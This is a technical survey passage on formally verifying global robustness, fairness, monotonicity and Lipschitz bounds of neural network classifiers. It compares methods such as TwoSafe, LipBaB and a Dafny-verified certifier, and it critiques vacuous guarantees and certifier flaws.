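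TwoSafe carries three zonotopes through the layers, one for each copy of the network and one for the difference between them. At the output, it looks for two different classes such that one wins in the first copy with enough confidence and the other wins in the second. A confidence above κ always implies a logit lead of at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)), however many classes there are (about 2.2 for κ = 0.9), so TwoSafe doesn't have to approximate softmax with segments. It solves a linear program for each pair of classes, and if none of the programs has a solution, the property holds.

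If a linear program's solution turns out to be a false alarm, TwoSafe splits the problem by halving the range of one of the coefficients. Halving the input box instead would miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut.

Athavale and colleagues also introduce a weaker, symmetric property, which requires nearby inputs to get the same class only if the network is confident about both. Suppose the network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence, but after a small change labels it "cat" with 60%. With κ = 0.8, this violates the original property but not the symmetric one. The weaker version makes sense if a person reviews every answer below 80%, although it doesn't stop an attacker from forcing such reviews.

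The next table gives the lowest threshold that TwoSafe proved for each network and tolerance, among thresholds from 0.6 to 0.99.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | δ | Original property | Symmetric property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 in 1.5 s | 0.6 in 2 s |
| Particle classification | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 in 0.7 s | 0.8 in 58 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 in 1.9 h | 0.6 in 1.9 h |
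| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 in 1.4 s | 0.6 in 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 in 2.5 s | 0.9 in 11 s |

The particle network comes from work at CERN, and the activity network uses phone sensor data to infer whether a person is walking, standing and so on. The result for the activity network is the most impressive of these because it covers the full range of all 561 inputs and TwoSafe needed no splits. With δ = 0.01 and κ = 0.6, TwoSafe found a real counterexample even to the symmetric property.

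The ACAS Xu result covers much less, only a small part of the situations in which the system would have to work. Two of the five inputs vary over a range of length 1, but the other three stay within ranges of length 0.08, 0.05 and 0.05.

TwoSafe's speed can be compared with the 2024 method's only on the law-student problems, the only ones both methods solved. There, TwoSafe took 28% and 39% less time on the original property and about the same time on the symmetric one. On the other networks, the older method ran out of time or memory or reported false alarms, so TwoSafe's main improvement is that it can handle more networks.

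VHAGaR found almost exact bounds for a network with 2,077 neurons two years before Athavale and colleagues wrote that earlier verifiers of global robustness were limited to networks with at most tens of neurons. That limit applies to their own 2024 method, but they do not mention VHAGaR. VHAGaR verifies a closely related property, because a confidence above κ implies a lead above ln(κ/(1 − κ)). A lead that is sufficient for every class therefore also gives a sufficient κ. Verifiers for bounded output change, such as SABRE by Fukuda and colleagues, also handle thousands of neurons. TwoSafe's advantages over VHAGaR are its speed on the activity network and its direct use of softmax.

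### Can the guarantee be empty?

A property that covers only inputs classified with high confidence holds automatically if there are no such inputs. Developers can make this happen by lowering the classifier's confidence, without changing any of its predictions. *Trust, but Verify* (2023) describes a calibration method that divides all of an input's class scores by the same number, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class.

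In the one-input example, dividing the scores by 10 reduces the largest gap from 4 to 0.4 and the highest confidence from 0.98 to 0.60. No input then exceeds the threshold κ = 0.69, so the property holds for every δ. Multiplying the original scores by 10 instead makes the property fail at κ = 0.69 and δ = 0.1, and the lowest threshold that works is then 0.9997. All three networks make the same decision on every input, so the same input changes alter their decisions.

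Real networks differ in scale by similar amounts. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's digit networks, for example, have maximum leads of 3.3 and 147. A lead of 3.3 gives a confidence of at most 0.96, so at κ = 0.99 the first network would pass for any δ, and the proof would cover no images. On the second, a change of 0.05 per pixel can alter the class of inputs with a lead of about 37. Softmax gives those inputs a confidence within one part in a trillion of 1, so the usual thresholds would be far too low to exclude them.

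Some of the 2024 results may hold only because no input is confident enough for them to apply. Athavale and colleagues state that the German Credit network is robust at all input distances once the confidence is at least 0.75. If the distance δ is large enough to reach from any applicant to any other, a confident applicant must have the same class as everyone else in the domain. But the network uses both classes, since Marabou found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7. Taken literally, the claim therefore implies that no applicant exceeds the threshold. The tests went up to a distance of 1.0, which spans the domain if every input runs from 0 to 1, but the paper doesn't give the scale.

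Athavale and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that a network with low confidence can satisfy the property vacuously. They replied that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, because its confidence should match its accuracy, and that other research deals with such miscalibration. This addresses networks whose scores are deliberately shrunk, but a well-calibrated network may still have few qualifying inputs. The German Credit network is right 71% of the time, so if it were perfectly calibrated, its average confidence would be 71%, below the certified threshold of 75%.

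The 2026 paper includes a partial check, in which TwoSafe tests whether the network's confidence exceeds the threshold at the centre of any zonotope. It found such an input for every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proofs, which took up to two hours, may hold only because no input exceeds the threshold. For the other networks, the check shows only that at least one confident input exists, and that input may not resemble anything a sensor would record.

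Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also compare the sufficient lead with the leads of real images, for 50 combinations of network and change. In 15 of them, even the lower limit on the sufficient lead is above the lead of the most confident image in the dataset, so on average over the classes the guarantee covers none of its images. For example, it covers none of the 70,000 digits when rotations of 10 degrees are allowed. In another 31, the proved upper limit is below the most confident image's lead, so the guarantee covers at least one real image. In the remaining four, the gap between the limits is too wide to tell.

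None of the three papers reports what share of real inputs exceeds a certified threshold. Measuring it takes one ordinary run of the network on its test data, which requires far less computation than the proof. The share would also reveal shrunken scores, because at a fixed κ it falls towards zero as the scores shrink. If a developer lowers κ to match, a two-class network exempts exactly the same inputs as before, so rescaling gains nothing. Dividing the scores by a different number for each input, as in *Trust, but Verify*, could change which inputs are exempt. A developer could use this to lower the network's confidence only where small changes are dangerous, and the share of test inputs still above κ would show how many confident answers remain.

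## How are monotonicity and bounded sensitivity proved, and can one method cover every property?

Unlike robustness and fairness, which limit whether a network's answer may change, monotonicity limits the direction in which it may change. A network is monotone in an input if raising that input, with all the others held fixed, never lowers the output. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an admissions model that violates this by preferring student X to student Y, although Y has the higher score and the two are otherwise identical.

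In banking, this is partly a legal matter. Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024) explain in *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* that EU rules require banks' internal models for rating credit risk to give plausible and intuitive estimates. A model's estimates are not plausible or intuitive if a better credit history lowers the chance of a loan.

Plotting a prediction against one input at a time can miss monotonicity violations. Liu and colleagues trained a network on the COMPAS data, where the predicted risk should rise with four counts from the defendant's criminal record. For one defendant, they plotted the prediction against each count separately, and it never fell as the count rose. Yet they found an input that got a higher risk score than this defendant despite having equal or lower values for all four counts and the same values for everything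 else. Each plot holds the other three counts at the defendant's values, so it doesn't show how the prediction behaves when those counts differ.

### Finding the smallest slope

A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and within each piece the output has a constant slope with respect to each input. The network is monotone in a given input exactly when none of the slopes for that input is negative. Monotonicity is defined by comparing two runs of the network, but this check needs only one copy of it.

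For a network with one hidden layer, the slope is a sum over the active ReLUs, each contributing the weight on its link from the input times the weight on its link to the output. Liu and colleagues give every ReLU a 0–1 variable that records whether it is active. A mixed-integer optimiser then finds the smallest slope anywhere in the domain. If that slope is zero or more, the network is monotone. The optimiser can stop as soon as its lower bound on the smallest slope reaches zero.

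The small network from the first section, which computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) on inputs between 0 and 1, shows why the optimiser has to consider which ReLUs can be active together. When active, the first ReLU adds 1 to the network's slope in x₂ and the second subtracts 1. Because x₁ + x₂ is never negative on this domain, the first ReLU always adds its 1, so the slope is either 0 or 1 and the network is monotone in x₂. If the second ReLU could be active without the first, the slope could be −1 and the network would not be monotone in x₂.

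A simpler test uses only the signs of the weights. If every path from an input to the output has a positive product of weights, the network must be monotone. The small network fails this test because of its negative path from x₂, and so do the networks that Liu and colleagues trained. In one of them, 42,972 of 100,000 paths were negative. Developers can force all weights to be non-negative, but a ReLU network with such weights is always convex, so its slopes never decrease as an input rises. It can't represent, for example, a risk that rises quickly with the first few convictions and then levels off.

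### Training until the check passes

With 100 hidden neurons, the check took less than four seconds on a computer with 48 processor cores. Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical once the number of 0–1 variables reaches about 1,000, so they split deeper networks into pairs of layers and check each pair separately. If every pair is monotone, the whole network is too, because raising the input can only raise the output of each later pair.

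The method can reject a network that is monotone. If one pair of layers turns every rise into a fall and the next pair turns that fall back into a rise, the whole network is monotone but neither pair is. To avoid such cases, Liu and colleagues train each pair to be monotone. They also connect the monotone inputs to only half of the neurons at the end of each pair, and leave the other half unconstrained so that the remaining inputs can raise or lower the output.

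The training procedure penalises negative slopes, which it measures at 1,024 random points of the domain in each step. The optimiser then checks the trained network. If the check fails, the procedure multiplies the penalty's weight by ten and trains again.

The original penalty always left the smallest slope slightly below zero, so Liu and colleagues added a small positive constant to the formula. As printed, the new formula leaves slightly negative slopes unpenalized instead of pushing slopes slightly above zero, which looks like a sign error. This doesn't affect the guarantee, which comes from the check rather than the penalty.

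The next table compares the resulting networks with the best of six other methods that produce monotone models. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Task | Monotone inputs | New method | Best other method | Non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, accuracy | 4 of 13 | 68.8% | 68.5% | 67.3% |
| Loan defaults, accuracy | 5 of 28 | 65.2% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| Chest X-rays, accuracy | 2 of 4, plus an image | 66.3% | 65.4% | 64.7% |
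| Blog comments, error | 8 of 276 | 0.158 | 0.161 | 0.168 |

The gains in accuracy are small, and on the loan data they are no larger than the variation between runs. On the X-ray data, the gain came from also training the network that processes the images, which the best alternative can't do. Without that training, accuracy was 62.3%, lower than every other method's. The stronger result is that ordinary networks can be proved monotone and still match the accuracy of specialised designs that have more parameters. All six alternatives are monotone too, so the comparison doesn't measure how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy.

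### Smooth networks

A network with smooth activation functions has no linear pieces, so its slopes vary continuously. Polo-Molina and colleagues developed an algorithm, LipVor, that proves such a network monotone by measuring the slope at finitely many points. The algorithm needs an upper bound L on how fast the slope can change. If a point has positive slope s, the slope stays positive everywhere within a distance of less than s/L from that point.

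Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1, and its slope changes by at most 2 per unit of input. If the slope is 0.6 at 0.25, it stays positive within 0.3 of that point. If the slope is 0.8 at 0.75, it stays positive within 0.4 of that point. These two intervals cover the whole domain, so two measurements prove that the network is monotone.

With more than one input variable, the intervals become balls, and it is harder to tell whether they cover the domain. LipVor assigns every location in the domain to the nearest measured point, which divides the domain into Voronoi cells. If each ball reaches the farthest corner of its point's cell, the balls together cover the domain.

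Finitely many robustness certificates can't cover a box because they must leave a gap at the decision boundary. Monotonicity certificates can cover it without a gap if the network's slope is positive everywhere. If the slope is zero at some point, the certified balls shrink to nothing as they approach it, so LipVor can't finish, even though the network may still be monotone.

In practice, LipVor requires access to the network's weights, because Polo-Molina and colleagues use them to derive a bound on L. They describe LipVor as a method for black-box models, which one can only run on chosen inputs, but no number of runs can establish L, because the slope could change sharply between the tested points.

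The number of points also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Covering a ten-dimensional box with sides of 1 takes more than 400,000 balls of radius at most 0.25, because each ball has so little volume.

### Multiplying layer norms

LipVor's L is a Lipschitz bound on the network's slope. A Lipschitz bound of K on the network itself limits its sensitivity, so any two inputs at most δ apart give outputs at most Kδ apart. K therefore gives a global robustness guarantee for every δ, whereas the methods described earlier for bounding output change need a new calculation for each δ.

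The quickest way to bound a network's sensitivity is to multiply the norms of its layers. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can enlarge a change in its input. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so the product is a bound for the whole network.

In the small network, we measure a change by the largest change in any coordinate. The hidden layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and each can change by twice as much as the inputs, so this layer has norm 2. The output layer adds two numbers, so it also has norm 2. The product of the norms is 4, but the true Lipschitz constant is 2, because the two hidden values cannot both rise by the full amount at once. The value x₁ + x₂ rises fastest when both inputs rise, while x₁ − x₂ rises fastest when x₁ rises and x₂ falls.

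The accuracy of the bound also depends on the choice of distance. With Euclidean (straight-line) distance, each layer of this network has norm √2, and the product of the norms, 2, equals the network's maximum sensitivity.

### Computing the constant exactly

*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) computes the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network by branch and bound. Within each linear piece of the network, the slopes are fixed and determine that piece's Lipschitz constant. The network's constant is the largest among all the pieces in the domain.

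Since there may be too many pieces to list, LipBaB first treats each undetermined ReLU as passing on anywhere between none and all of a change. In the small network, only the second ReLU is undetermined, so the slope is between 1 and 2 in x₁ and between 0 and 1 in x₂. Adding the largest absolute value of each gives a bound of 2 + 1 = 3, which is better than 4. LipBaB then splits the domain where the ReLU switches. The slopes are 2 and 0 on one side and 1 and 1 on the other. Both pairs add up to 2, the exact constant.

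On larger networks, LipBaB always splits the region with the largest bound and stops when that region is a single linear piece. If a user stops it early, the largest remaining bound is still valid.

For a network with 90 hidden neurons and ten inputs, LipBaB lowered its initial bound from 272 to the exact value of 39 in one minute. But each input ranged only from 0 to 0.1, a region that Bhowmick and colleagues chose arbitrarily. This region has one ten-billionth the volume of a box with sides of 1.

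*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extended the method to other piecewise linear activation functions and ran it over all real inputs rather than over a box. The table shows some of the results for ReLU networks with Euclidean distance. The first row gives averages over 20 networks that learned the absolute value function, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

| Training data | Hidden neurons | Product of layer norms | Exact constant | Time for exact constant |
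|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | not given | 3.12 | 1.15 | 0.03 s |
| Abalone | 32 | 14.27 | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Bike sharing | 44 | 30,848 | 10,802 | 10.9 h |

The product was 1.3 to 2.9 times too large in these cases. Exact computation was slow even for such small networks, and it didn't finish within 12 hours for a network with 48 hidden ReLUs trained on wine data.

The size of the domain had a large effect, as it did for Libra's fairness proofs. Splittgerber tested another wine network with 48 hidden neurons, which sorts pairs of values instead of using ReLUs. The computation took 5 seconds with each input between −0.1 and 0.1, and 6 minutes with each input between −1 and 1, which was almost as long as over all real inputs.

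Splittgerber also ran LipSDP, a method meant to find an upper bound by numerical optimisation. Its results were often close to the exact constant, and it was often much faster. On the bike-sharing ReLU network, however, two of its variants didn't converge, and a third returned 5,895, which is below the true constant of 10,802, so a robustness guarantee based on it would have been false.

### A classifier that is robust by construction

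A Lipschitz bound can also turn an existing classifier into one that is globally robust. Leino and colleagues do this with their extra class, "not robust here". Suppose a network gives its highest score, yⱼ, to class j, and Kᵢ is a Lipschitz bound on the score of class i. If the input changes by at most r, yⱼ can fall by at most Kⱼr and a rival score yᵢ can rise by at most Kᵢr. The extra class therefore gets the score

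max over i ≠ j of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)r.

If yⱼ is higher than this, no other class can score higher than j on any input within distance r, and the classifier outputs j. Otherwise, it outputs the extra class.

Leino and colleagues set r to δ/2 to make the classifier globally robust for changes of up to δ. If two inputs at most δ apart both get ordinary classes, the point halfway between them is within δ/2 of each. The original network must give that point the same class as each input, so the two inputs have the same class.

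For example, the two scores of the one-input classifier from the previous section differ by 8(x − 0.5). If the scores have slopes of 4 and −4, then δ = 0.1 requires a lead of (4 + 4) × 0.05 = 0.4. The classifier therefore gives the extra class between 0.45 and 0.55, which leaves a gap exactly 0.1 wide between the two ordinary classes.

This rule also prevents developers from making the guarantee look stronger by rescaling the scores, which they could do with a confidence threshold. Multiplying all the scores by 10 also multiplies the Lipschitz bounds by 10, so the same inputs still get the extra class.

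An ordinary network's Lipschitz bounds are usually so large that the extra class would score highest on almost every input. Leino and colleagues therefore include the extra class during training and always count it as a wrong answer. This trains the network to keep its scores from changing more steeply than necessary. On the MNIST digits, with a Euclidean radius of 1.58, they reported that 63% of test images were both correctly classified and certified.

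Leino and colleagues prove that a single bound for the whole domain can certify as many images as separate bounds around each image. For any finite set of points that a network can certify with separate bounds, there is a classifier that makes the same predictions on them and certifies them all with one global bound. Its scores grow in proportion to the distance from the decision boundary, so they are equally steep everywhere. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this classifier, or that the product of layer norms will be close to the classifier's true Lipschitz constant.

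### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

This approach needs no search over the input domain, but its guarantee holds only if the program computes the bounds correctly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three flaws in Leino and colleagues' program.

The most serious flaw made the program underestimate the norms of layers with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. This barely changed the true Lipschitz constants, but the program then certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust within a radius of 1.58. They found successful attacks on 8,682 of these certified images.

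Another flaw made the program certify any input whose scores are all equal, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. The third flaw came from rounding, which turned the Lipschitz bounds of networks with extremely small weights into zero.

Even without these flaws, the program's method for computing norms isn't sound. It starts from a random vector, repeatedly applies the layer's weights, and measures how much the vector grows. The result approaches the norm from below, so it is too small whenever the program stops early.

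Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier that approaches the norm from above. It starts with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, which is never smaller than the layer's norm. Each round then multiplies the current matrix by its own transpose, and after n rounds the certifier takes the 2ⁿ-th root of the result's Frobenius norm. For the hidden layer of the small network, this gives 2 initially, 1.68 after one round and 1.54 after two, compared with a true value of about 1.41. After 11 rounds, the error is below 0.02%.

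The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool that checks whether code meets a formal specification. Dafny verified that whenever the certifier approves an output for a radius δ, every input that produces this output keeps its class under any change of Euclidean size δ or less. Because the proof is about the certifier's code, one proof covers every network the certifier accepts.

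The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices and vectors. The certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that layers usually add to their sums. It calculates with exact fractions, and the specification assumes that the network also computes exactly. Real networks round their results, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the network as it runs.

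The next table gives the results on 10,000 test images for each dataset.

| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Radius δ | Certified | Certified and correct | Time to compute bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,024 | 98.4% | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 min |
| Clothing | 1,664 | 89.1% | 0.25 | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 h |

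After this, checking an output takes about 8 milliseconds. On the same networks, Leino and colleagues' program certified at most 0.3 percentage points more images, so its flaws made little difference for networks that nobody had manipulated. For the digits, attacks changed the class of about 2.5% of the images, so the certifier missed at most 1.7% of images that are truly robust.

The radii are small, though. On the digits, a radius of 0.3 allows someone to change one pixel by 0.3 or all 784 pixels by about 0.011 each. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale exceeds the radius. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low because the certifier requires a simple type of network. More advanced designs are certified and correct on 78.1% of images at the same radius, but without a verified certifier.

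### One construction for many properties

Each of these methods handles only one kind of property. Boetius and Leue generalised the two-copy encoding so that an existing verifier can check many global properties. A small generator network turns a point w from a box W into the inputs to compare, x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ᵛ⁾, and a copy of the tested network f runs on each. A small checker network then computes a score from all these inputs and outputs. The score is zero or more exactly when they meet the requirement.

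Together, these parts form one larger network:

N(w) = checker(x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵛ⁾, f(x⁽¹⁾), …, f(x⁽ᵛ⁾)), where (x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵛ⁾) = generator(w).

They prove that f has the property if and only if N(w) is at least 0 for every w in W. This follows directly from the definitions, because the generator produces all the relevant groups of inputs and the checker's score is at least 0 exactly when a group meets the requirement.

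For a Lipschitz bound K, for example, the generator passes any two inputs to the checker, which computes K times the distance between the inputs minus the distance between their outputs. This only tests a proposed K, whereas LipBaB finds the smallest valid K.

The generator must produce exactly the right groups of inputs. A verifier could prove a false property if some groups are missing, or report a false violation if there are extra ones, as happens in Boetius and Leue's monotonicity example.

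### Correcting the monotonicity example

Boetius and Leue consider an output that must not rise when input i rises. For an output that must not fall, only the sign of the checker's score changes. Their generator takes two arbitrary points from the input domain and, if necessary, swaps their values of input i so that the second point has the higher one. It leaves all other values unchanged, so they can differ between the two runs. The preprint and the version published in October 2023 both define the property this way.

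The small network is monotone in x₁, but it fails this test. It outputs x₁ plus the larger of its two inputs, so it gives 1.5 for (0.5, 1) and 1.2 for (0.6, 0). The output falls as x₁ rises, but only because x₂ falls from 1 to 0.

Only a function that ignores every input except input i can pass. If two inputs have the same value of input i, each counts as at least as high as the other, so neither output may be lower. The two outputs must therefore be equal, whatever the remaining values are.

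To correct this, both runs must share the other inputs, as they do in Boetius and Leue's fairness example. The generator can take one input x from the domain and one extra number t from the range of input i, and produce

x⁽¹⁾ = x with xᵢ replaced by min(xᵢ, t),

x⁽²⁾ = x with xᵢ replaced by max(xᵢ, t).

This generator produces exactly the pairs that differ only in input i. The theorem applies because ReLUs can compute the minimum and maximum exactly. For an output that must not decrease, the checker computes f(x⁽²⁾) − f(x⁽¹⁾). For the small network with x = (0.5, 1) and t = 0.6, the two inputs are (0.5, 1) and (0.6, 1), the outputs are 1.5 and 1.6, and the score is 0.1. The correction also makes the verifier's task smaller, because for a network with n inputs, N has n + 1 inputs instead of 2n.

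The corrected property may still be hard for a verifier that relies on over-approximation. When t equals xᵢ, the two inputs are identical and the score is exactly 0, so the smallest score can't be above 0. Any slack in the verifier's bounds then makes the lower bound negative, and the proof fails. Dividing the input domain into smaller boxes doesn't help, because some boxes always contain points where t equals xᵢ. Lipschitz bounds have the same problem whenever the two inputs coincide. The slope check that Liu and colleagues use avoids it if the smallest slope is above zero, because the bounds can then be slightly loose and still give a proof.

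### Which verifiers can use the construction?

A verifier may still take too long to decide a property expressed in this form. Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work. They recommended trying α,β-CROWN, a verifier that already accepts networks with such branching structures, and wrote that their construction doesn't remove the need for specialised techniques such as the interleaving encoding.

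The construction also doesn't cover every property. It handles requirements that must hold for every group of inputs, but not questions that alternate between "there is" and "for every", such as whether a single patch of pixels works as a backdoor on all images. The checker must also compute the requirement exactly. ReLUs can compute the largest change in any coordinate, but not Euclidean distance or softmax confidence, so a verifier would need to support functions other than ReLU or approximate them.

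General-purpose verifiers have since had mixed results. Marabou was enough for the 2024 proofs by Athavale and colleagues on very small networks, but it gave no useful limits for Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's image classifiers. Their own verifier did much better by using known relations between the two copies, which a general-purpose verifier given only the combined network N would have to derive itself.

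## Do these results show that guarantees for all inputs are feasible?

Boetius and Leue did not test their own construction, so their case for feasibility relies on other people's results. Their argument can be set out like this:

Premise 1: In 2017, verifying global robustness was infeasible with the verifiers then available.

Premise 2: Later methods verified global robustness and fairness.

Conclusion: Strong guarantees for all possible inputs are feasible.

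The first premise refers to Katz and colleagues' experiments with Reluplex. The second refers to Wang and colleagues' bounds on output change and Urban and colleagues' fairness analysis.

Boetius and Leue are right if their argument is read most favourably, as a claim that the 2017 barrier was not fundamental. A few successes are enough to show this, and the worst-case complexity results never ruled them out. The evidence has also improved since 2023. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen found nearly exact answers for a network with 2,077 neurons, and Athavale and colleagues proved a property over the full range of 561 inputs in seconds.

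Still, the two premises concern different tasks. Katz and colleagues wanted to determine exactly whether a network is robust for a given δ and ε. Computing exact answers was still very slow in 2022, when Reluplex couldn't finish checking a network with 32 neurons within a day. Wang and colleagues reached 5,824 neurons by accepting an upper bound on ε instead. Boetius and Leue define a verifier as both sound and complete, so the method they cite for global robustness is not a verifier by their definition.

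The argument is weaker as a claim about networks in general. Two successes on chosen examples don't show how typical those examples are, so someone who has trained a network can't tell from them whether a guarantee is available for it. The strength of the guarantees is also debatable. In a footnote, Boetius and Leue call the fairness property "an overly simplistic fairness criterion", because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the sensitive attribute from the network.

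A verifier can also succeed without providing a guarantee, by finding a counterexample. Biswas and Rajan, for example, refuted fairness for 19 of 25 networks and proved it for none. A faster verifier would only have found these violations sooner. A guarantee requires first training a network that has the property.

### Do trained networks have few activation patterns?

Boetius and Leue suggest a possible explanation for the progress since 2017. A network with N ReLUs could have up to 2^N activation patterns, but real networks seem to use far fewer, which could make branch and bound efficient. If correct, this explanation would support the general claim, because it would also apply to networks that nobody has tried to verify yet.

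These results come from *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), which counts activation regions. An activation region is the set of all inputs that produce a particular activation pattern. The network is linear within each region, so a verifier that could list all the regions could settle linear properties exactly by checking each region.

In a network with a single input, a new region starts whenever a ReLU switches on or off as the input rises. For one ReLU to switch many times, the value it receives must cross its switching point repeatedly. That requires slopes that are either very steep or coordinated with the switching point, and both are unlikely in a randomly initialised network. Each ReLU therefore switches only a few times per unit of input, so the number of regions grows in proportion to the number of ReLUs, N, however many layers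 the network has. With n inputs, the same reasoning in every direction gives a number of regions that grows like N to the power n.

The theorem makes this precise for a feed-forward ReLU network with one output, random weights and biases, and no weight that appears in two places. It has these conditions:

- The weights have a joint probability density. So does any group of biases, given the weights and the other biases.
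- There is a constant C₁ such that, for every neuron, every input and every whole number m ≥ 1, the average of the m-th power of the length of the neuron's gradient is at most C₁^m.
- There is a constant C₂ such that the density of any k biases, given everything else, is at most C₂^k.

Then there are positive constants s₀ and T, which depend on C₁ and C₂, such that every cube with side s greater than s₀ satisfies

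(average number of activation regions in the cube) / sⁿ ≤ (TN)ⁿ/n! if N ≥ n, and ≤ 2^N if N ≤ n.

This is an average over random networks, so it doesn't limit the number of regions in any particular trained network. The theorem applies even when the weights are strongly correlated, as they are after training, but Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that C₁ and C₂ aren't guaranteed to stay bounded during training.

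They therefore also counted regions during training. For networks learning to classify handwritten digits, they took planes through the space of images and found about N²/2 regions in each, as the theory predicts for two dimensions. Over 20 passes through the training data, the number fell slightly and then recovered. They also tried to increase it by training a network with 96 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in a plane, a task that rewards having many regions. The prediction was 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and training raised the number by only a small factor.

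This is convincing evidence about lines and planes, but a verifier must handle every dimension of the input, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### What the theorem gives for real networks

Hanin and Rolnick do not give a value for T, but they argue informally that the average number of regions across the entire input space is at most about Nⁿ/n!, which is the theorem's formula with T = 1. The next table applies that formula to networks from earlier sections. It uses the theorem's other case, 2^N, for networks with more inputs than neurons.

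| Network | Inputs | Neurons | Estimated limit on regions | Conceivable patterns, 2^N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Particle classification | 16 | 80 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| German Credit | 17 | 20 | 3.7 × 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
| Adult Census | 23 | 20 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |
| Digits | 784 | 5,824 | 10¹⁰²¹ | 10¹⁷⁵³ |

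For ACAS Xu, the reduction is from 10⁹⁰ patterns to 2 × 10¹⁰ regions. A computer that checked a billion per second would finish the regions in 20 seconds, but could never get through all the patterns. Properties of pairs of inputs are harder to check because the two inputs can have different patterns. The number of combinations can be as high as the square of the number of regions, about 4 × 10²⁰, although nearby inputs often share a pattern.

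Counting regions does not help with the small tabular networks. For German Credit, the estimate Nⁿ/n! exceeds the number of conceivable patterns because it is only accurate when neurons greatly outnumber inputs. The exact formula for a network with one hidden layer gives 1,048,365 regions, almost as many as the 1,048,576 conceivable patterns. For Adult Census and activity recognition, inputs outnumber neurons, and the limit is 2^N, which holds for every ReLU network without any theorem.

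For the digit network, the estimate shortens the number by more than 700 digits, but it still has over 1,000. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to this network, because it is convolutional and uses the same weights at many positions in the image. Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for convolutional networks but have not checked the details.

### What made the proofs possible?

Libra's fairness results fit the idea that few patterns matter, even though the theorem doesn't predict them. On the Adult Census network with 20 neurons, where Libra covered almost the whole domain, its exact backward pass analyzed only 40 groups of regions. Each group had at most two undetermined ReLUs, which left at most 160 of about a million possible combinations of ReLU states.

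Another of Urban and colleagues' runs shows how much time this saves. For an Adult Census network with ten neurons, they set the limits so that Libra analysed the whole domain in one piece, with up to 1,024 combinations, which took 56 minutes. If the time doubled with every additional neuron, the same approach would take about 40 days for 20 neurons, whereas Libra needed an hour and a half.

These results give no further evidence that such guarantees are feasible. Libra explored no patterns for the network with 320 neurons, but this was because it left so much of the domain undecided.

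The methods that handled larger networks don't depend on having few patterns. The interleaving method never lists patterns. Athavale and colleagues' verifier, TwoSafe, proved its result for the activity network without splitting the problem once, although the theorem's upper bound for that network is 10¹⁵⁰ regions. On ACAS Xu, with δ = 0.001, TwoSafe split the symmetric problem 2,838 times for a confidence threshold of 0.99 and 168,798 times for 0.6. Both cases had the same network and domain, and therefore the same number of activation regions, so the difficulty came from how close the property was to failing.

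I expect the better explanation is that some networks are easy to approximate. A verifier with tight enough bounds can cover a huge number of regions in a single calculation, while one with loose bounds may be unable to handle even a moderate number. Training strongly affects how easy a network is to approximate. Athavale and colleagues got their most impressive result on the activity network, whose developers had penalized large weights during training. They note that this penalty also helps with other verification problems, so the network was unusually suitable for verification.

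### The results side by side

The next table collects the main results over whole domains, along with two that cover only part of one.

| Property | Method | Neurons | Inputs | Domain | Precision | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output change | Mixed-integer program | 32 | not given | full box | exact | 74 s | found ε = 0.0481 |
| Output change | Interleaving | 5,824 | 784 | full box | approximate | 3.5 h | proved ε = 1.521 and 1.175 for two scores |
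| Output change | SABRE | 9,518 | 784 | small box around one image | approximate | up to 10 min per problem | solved 50 of 156 problems |
| Causal fairness | Libra | 20 | 23 | full box | exact | 1.5 h | reached a verdict on 99.9% of the domain |
| Causal fairness | Libra | 320 | 23 | full box | approximate (forward pass only) | 9.7 h | proved fairness on 24.3% of the domain |
| Confident answers (score lead) | VHAGaR | 2,077 | 784 | full box | nearly exact for most changes | up to 3 h per pair of classes | proved sufficient leads |
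| Confident answers (softmax) | TwoSafe | 500 | 561 | full box | approximate | 1.4 s | proved for δ = 0.001, κ = 0.6 |
| Confident answers (softmax, symmetric) | TwoSafe | 500 | 561 | full box | real counterexample | 11 s | refuted for δ = 0.01, κ = 0.6 |
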